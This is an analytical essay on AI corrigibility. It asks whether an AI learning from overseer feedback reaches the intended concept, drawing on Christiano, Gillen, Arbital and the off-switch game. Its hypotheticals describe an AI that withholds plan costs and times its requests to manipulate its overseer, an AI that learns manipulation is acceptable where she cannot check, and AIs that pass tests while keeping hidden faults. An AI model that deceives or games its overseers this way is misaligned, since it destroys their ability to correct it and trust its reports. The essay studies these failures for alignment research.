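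*On corrigibility and its basin* (Hobson, 2022) defines the basin as all the programs that are corrigible enough for human programmers to make them fully corrigible. An AI that is perfect except that it shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana is well inside, because its programmers can ask it about glitches and tell it to remove this one. The basin is larger for more skilled programmers, and for someone good enough at programming AI, it would include even an empty Python terminal. Whether an AI is in the basin therefore depends on both its willingness to help and its overseers' ability to find and repair its faults.

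### The objection and its premises

The theorems on misspecified learners suggest an objection, which has three premises:

1. The AI refines its concept of corrigibility by something like conditioning on its overseers' feedback.
2. The intended notion, and everything near it, has no weight in the AI's hypothesis set.
3. Nothing else enlarges that set.

If all three hold, the AI settles on whichever of its wrong concepts best predicts the feedback, and grows more confident in it as feedback accumulates. This is an inference from Berk's theorem, with concepts in place of coins. Neither Christiano nor Harms puts the problem this way, though Carey used games to make a similar point about reward functions.

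Each hypothesis here is a candidate concept of corrigibility. It classifies possible actions as corrigible or not and predicts how the overseers will react to each. The evidence is the overseers' corrections, approvals and explanations.

In Berk's theorem, the truth is whatever process generates the data. Here, that process is how the overseers actually respond, including when they are tired or deceived. It may not match the intended notion of corrigibility, which the makers want the AI to learn. An AI that learned to predict every response perfectly would know that overseers approve of deceptions they fail to notice.

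There may also be more than one intended concept. The LessWrong wiki's entry on corrigibility describes a weaker form, in which the AI doesn't interfere with attempts to correct it, and a stronger form, in which it would rebuild its shutdown button if someone destroyed it. Nayebi (2026) restates a definition with five conditions, the first being that the AI shuts down when asked. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists and that people can state it in advance.

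This variety weakens the objection, because any of several notions of corrigibility might be good enough. Hobson gives the example of an AI that receives contradictory instructions. It could follow the earlier one, follow the later one, obey the more senior person, toss a coin, or stop and report an error. Its overseers could switch it to a different policy just by telling it to. For the objection to hold, the AI's hypothesis set would have to exclude every acceptable notion and every notion close enough to work nearly as well, as a bias of 0.5999 did for a coin with a bias of 0.6.

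Even an AI that learned exactly what its overseers want might inherit their faults. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that many powerful people prefer advisers who reinforce their existing beliefs. A corrigible AI would eventually lead to good values only if people tend to correct their own values over time. If they do, Dai argues, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from the same tendency, which weakens Christiano's case for preferring a corrigible one.

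### An AI that only does what it is told

Suppose an AI writes briefings for Iris, who decides whether to approve its plans. Every concept of corrigibility in its hypothesis set is a version of "do what the overseer says". The intended concept also forbids manipulating what she says. The AI leaves a plan's costs out of a briefing so that she will approve it. She finds out and tells it never to do that again.

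The AI treats her correction as a new instruction not to leave out costs, whereas under the intended concept it is one instance of a general rule against manipulating her. The AI obeys, and next time it wins approval by presenting the plan when she is in a hurry. She objects to that too, and the AI adds it to its list of forbidden techniques.

Suppose the AI considers two versions of its concept, which differ in how often Iris gives a new instruction after it uses a technique she hasn't yet forbidden. The rate is 10% in one version and 50% in the other, and the AI starts with equal probabilities. Iris actually gives a new instruction 90% of the time. Each new instruction multiplies the odds on the 50% version by 5, and each time she doesn't give one, the odds are multiplied by 5/9. After ten techniques and nine new instructions, the AI favours the 50% version by about 1.1 million to one.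 The AI has learned from these corrections that Iris gives new instructions more often than it might have thought, but it has learned nothing about manipulation in general.

The outcome would be different if the AI had given the intended notion a probability of one in a million, along with a forecast that Iris objects 90% of the time. Each objection would multiply the odds of the intended notion over the 50% version by 1.8, and each failure to object would multiply them by 0.2. After 40 techniques and 36 objections, the odds would favor the intended notion by about five to one.

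A comment on Dai's essay gives an extreme example of the wrong concept. An AI that thinks corrigibility is just doing what people say could install a control system in everyone that makes them always say the most important thing is to make more paperclips. The AI would then obey them perfectly. The commenter adds that almost anyone asked beforehand would have refused, and that an AI with even a cursory understanding of human values could predict this.

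Christiano's proposed AI would choose actions by estimating how happy the overseer would be with each, so it should predict that Iris would object to a plan it had picked for its power to manipulate her. The AI in the example can't predict this because all its concepts depend on instructions she has already given. The example therefore shows what would follow if an AI lacked the intended concept of corrigibility, but gives no reason to think that a real AI lacks it.

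### Whether the intended notion would be missing

Language models learn from text that already describes the intended notion, including Christiano's and Harms's essays and many ordinary discussions of honest advisers, obedience and manipulation. A model that can explain in its own words why Iris objected must be able to represent the idea. A model trained on this text is therefore very unlikely to exclude the intended notion and everything near it.

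The AI could still give the intended concept very little weight as a guide to its own behaviour. A commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) makes this point, describing an agent that looks after someone's interests while knowing that it doesn't fully understand them. The idea can be stated in one sentence, but such characters are extremely rare in human writing, so developers might need to supply extra examples. The experiments in which documents about Claude's constitution changed Claude's behaviour suggest that this can help.

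Enough feedback can overcome a small weight, provided the feedback favours the intended notion over its rivals.

### Changing the AI's concepts from outside

Conditioning is only one way to describe how an AI refines its values. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) used a probability distribution over values that changes with new information, but noted that one could instead think of a series of agents, each using new information to determine its successor's values. Christiano's argument concerns such a series, and a successor might have concepts its predecessor lacked. Gradient descent isn't conditioning either, so training could move a network to a concept it had not used before.

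Overseers can also change the hypothesis set themselves. If they see that the AI has the wrong concept, they can write new training documents, alter the network or start again, much as Gelman and Shalizi's statistician replaces a model that doesn't fit. This can work even if the AI lacks the intended concept, as long as it lets them make the change. An AI that does whatever Iris says will accept retraining if she orders it. If an AI obeys only polite requests, someone can politely ask it to obey all requests. Hudson aims to make AIs accept such changes regardless of their other goals.

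But some corrections have to pass through the AI's existing concepts. Hobson compares this to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. The probe reprograms itself when it receives the right message, and the engineers can switch it between many programming languages. If they switch it to an awkward language, they will have trouble switching it back. If they upload instructions that don't work, the probe stops responding to all future signals.

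Developers who keep an AI on their own computers have an advantage over those engineers, because gradient descent changes the weights whether or not the AI understands the correction. The comparison fits better when the AI has to interpret a written instruction or help train its successor. If Iris's AI wrote training documents about manipulation, it might list the techniques she has forbidden and leave out the general rule. Its successor could then start with the same narrow concept.

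A capable AI might also notice for itself that its concepts are failing. The same commenter on Gillen's essay suggests that about 30 bits of contrary evidence, or a one-in-a-billion coincidence, should make a good approximate Bayesian look for new hypotheses. Iris's AI would have nearly that much evidence after 50 techniques. If she had a 50% chance of objecting to each one, the chance of 45 or more objections would be about one in 475 million.

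This would be a sensible habit, but conditioning doesn't produce it, so the makers would have to build or train it in. The commenter also claims that a Bayesian always remains correctable, because an equally large amount of opposing evidence can reverse any high probability. That is true only if the alternative started with a positive probability.

### Concepts that pass the same tests

Even if the AI's hypothesis set includes the intended notion, feedback may not lead the AI to it. Suppose Iris's AI also considers a version of its original concept in which she objects to 90% of new techniques.

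| Concept | Expected objections to a new technique | May the AI use it until she objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Do what Iris says, and she seldom adds instructions | 10% | Yes |
| Do what Iris says, and she often adds instructions | 50% | Yes |
| Do what Iris says, and she almost always adds instructions | 90% | Yes |
| The intended notion | 90% | No |

The last two concepts predict her objections equally well, so her objections can't change the odds between them. If the AI starts out favouring the wrong one by a thousand to one, it will still do so after a million objections. Its forecasts are accurate, so it won't see a one-in-a-billion coincidence that could alert it to a problem.

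Iris could try to break the tie by telling the AI never to manipulate her. Even an AI that only does what she says would then have to stop, but it would need to work out what she means by "manipulate". It might learn to avoid all manipulation, or only manipulation that she would notice. These two rules differ only in cases she can't check.

Her mistakes could even count against the intended notion. Suppose she reviews 100 misleading briefings and objects to 95, missing the five on a technical subject she doesn't know well. Suppose also that the AI considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, she objects to all manipulation she notices but overlooks a random 5% of it. Under the second, she objects exactly when she knows the subject. The pattern of objections is about 420 million times as likely under the second, so the AI would conclude that manipulating her on technical subjects is acceptable.

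The intended notion would predict the overseer's feedback just as well if the AI combined it with an accurate account of her blind spots. Feedback alone would still not favour it, because an overseer who doesn't mind manipulation on technical subjects could give the same feedback. Overseers can get more evidence by using better detection methods or bringing in experts, but only about the cases those methods reach.

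### Knowing what people want and caring about it

An AI could also recognise the intended notion without being guided by it. The LessWrong question *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning what people want the easy step. Even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn this, because the knowledge would help it carry out its own plans.

In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms compared this with people's relationship to evolution. Natural selection favoured a desire for sex because it led to reproduction. People now understand this process very well, but they still use birth control, and understanding it hasn't made them want as many children as possible. An AI trained on people's approval could likewise come to value a thumbs-up for its own sake, even if it knew that its makers meant the thumbs-up only as a sign that they were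 satisfied.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates a related failure with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It will keep making paperclips no matter how often people correct its beliefs about colours.

An analysis of this kind may therefore need two hypothesis sets for an AI. One contains the AI's ideas of what its makers meant, and the other contains the concepts that could guide its actions. Because the AI learns from human text, the first set very likely contains the intended notion. Whether training gives that notion enough weight in the second set is a separate question.

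Training can sometimes connect the two. Teaching Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas also changed what it did when it faced a dilemma itself. Christiano hopes for a deep version of this, in which people supervise the individual steps of an AI's reasoning and corrigibility shapes those steps, rather than being a principle the AI looks up and considers. But he accepts that corrigibility learned this way could itself fail in unfamiliar situations, so it can't be the only protection against such failures.

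### When testing runs out of faults to find

Jeremy Gillen argues in a December 2025 essay that repeated testing and repair will soon remove the faults people can detect but leave the most important ones. He compares the developers of a corrigible AI to shipbuilders who can test their ship only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks, drag and poor handling under load, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. If they repair only what goes wrong on the lake, the ship won't be strong enough. They also need a theory of how the ocean differs, so they can estimate the force of its waves and test each part against it.

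For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with perhaps ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself, removed some of its own bad habits and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen gives several examples, based on human psychology, of faults that might appear only at this stage:

- **A habit that doesn't survive reflection.** The AI behaves well out of habit, then examines the habit and decides that it doesn't endorse it.
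- **An imagined overseer it outgrows.** The AI asks itself what its overseer would think, but only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. As it becomes more knowledgeable, it stops asking.
- **An imagined overseer with known blind spots.** The AI models its overseer in enough detail to avoid whatever the overseer would notice, while doing other things the overseer would reject on reflection.

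If developers respond to each fault they find by training the AI on examples of it, they may only teach it to pass the test that revealed the fault, which would remove their evidence of the problem. Even an AI that wanted to help might not solve this, because it would also have to guess what its motives will look like after future changes.

Gillen's argument is broader than the objection about missing concepts, because it applies even if the AI gives the intended notion some weight or doesn't learn by conditioning. In terms of the theorems, once the remaining concepts all pass every test that developers can run, more tests of the same kind can't change the odds between them. This restatement is an inference, but Gillen similarly describes the argument as one about underspecification.

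Gillen considers several ways developers might keep learning. They could go through the changes slowly, testing and retraining the AI as it takes on more research, but he replies that an AI capable of that research could recognise the tests and pass them. They could read the AI's written reasoning, but a motive the AI hasn't yet discovered won't appear there, and large models can also do a lot of thinking before they write anything down. He accepts that better tools for examining a network's internals would improve the odds, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly.

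A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI begins to notice a problem and reports it while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases, such as when an AI gradually notices that it knows more than its overseer and says so. But he thought an AI usually stops endorsing a habit as soon as it examines the habit. The commenter replied that people often take years to change a habit, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison with religion, but thought an AI that could modify itself would face fewer obstacles than a person.

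McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment*, replies that Gillen has shown that alignment is hard, but not that corrigibility is a worse aim than the alternatives. McCluskey argues that while an AI is only partly corrigible, sensible overseers would keep it away from unusual situations and prioritize making it more corrigible. An AI slightly better than human would also help them judge the danger and negotiate an international slowdown. A commenter objected that Harms's proposal had seemed to offer a good chance of success, rather than merely being the best of several bad options.

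Gillen's argument gives good reason to doubt that passing its tests shows an AI has the intended concept of corrigibility. His stronger conclusion, that this way of building advanced AI is "near guaranteed to fail", is less well supported. He reached it by imagining faults that would escape every test and making a rough, intuitive estimate of how likely each one is. He acknowledges that looking for such faults could lead him to overestimate the risk, though failing to imagine some of them could lead him to underestimate it. The estimate also depends on how much the conditions of real use differ from those of testing, which nobody has measured for AI.

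### Making self-doubt permanent

If no evidence can move a probability of zero or one, designers might protect an AI's deference by giving it a permanent belief that its own judgement may be flawed. Gillen attributes the underlying idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who originally conceived of a corrigible AI as one that somehow understands that it may be flawed and keeps this understanding as it learns.

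The off-switch game shows how this could work. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the AI's judgement is sound, −100 if it is flawed, and 0 if the plan is stopped. The AI can act at once or ask an overseer, who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| AI's probability that its judgement is flawed | Act at once | Ask the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 7.1 |
| 1.1% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |

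An ordinary learner that starts at 10% will lower this probability as its plans turn out well, and will stop asking the overseer once the probability falls below about 1.1%. If the designers fix the probability at 10%, the AI will keep asking. When its judgement is sound, asking lowers the average value of a plan by 1, because the overseer wrongly stops one good plan in ten.

The designers have to choose the right belief to make permanent. An AI could be permanently certain that it "may be flawed" in general and still put the chance of a flaw in its current plan at one in a million. It also has to believe that the overseer would do better. Ordinary uncertainty about values isn't enough, because an AI that can learn more about them by other means loses its reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that if nothing the AI could observe would settle which values are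 right, it acts on the average of the possibilities, as if it had a single fixed goal.

According to Arbital, the AI needs to believe that its reasoning will still be wrong after it has allowed for every sign that it is wrong, and that shutting down is the exception. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone in Damascus that they will die in whichever city they choose, whether they stay or flee to Aleppo. Decision theories disagree about how to reason here, and it isn't clear that any of them would give an AI the right kind of self-doubt.

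Gillen says it is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates certain abstract beliefs, but that doing this in a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement. To be useful, the AI would have to become confident about most things while always remaining unsure about some parts of its own reasoning. It would also have to preserve this doubt when it helped design its successor, even if the doubt looked like a defect.

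An AI that can never revise a belief will keep it even if it is wrong. A comment on Christiano's essay proposes giving an AI a prior of one on two statements: that human extinction would be astronomically bad, and that the AI itself is not human. The commenter admits that "human" gets harder to define in the long run. If the designers also fixed a poor definition, no later evidence could correct it. Permanent deference to "the overseer" carries the same risk. An AI that counted Iris's approval as genuine however it had obtained it could doubt its own judgement forever, ask her about every plan, and still manipulate her into saying yes.
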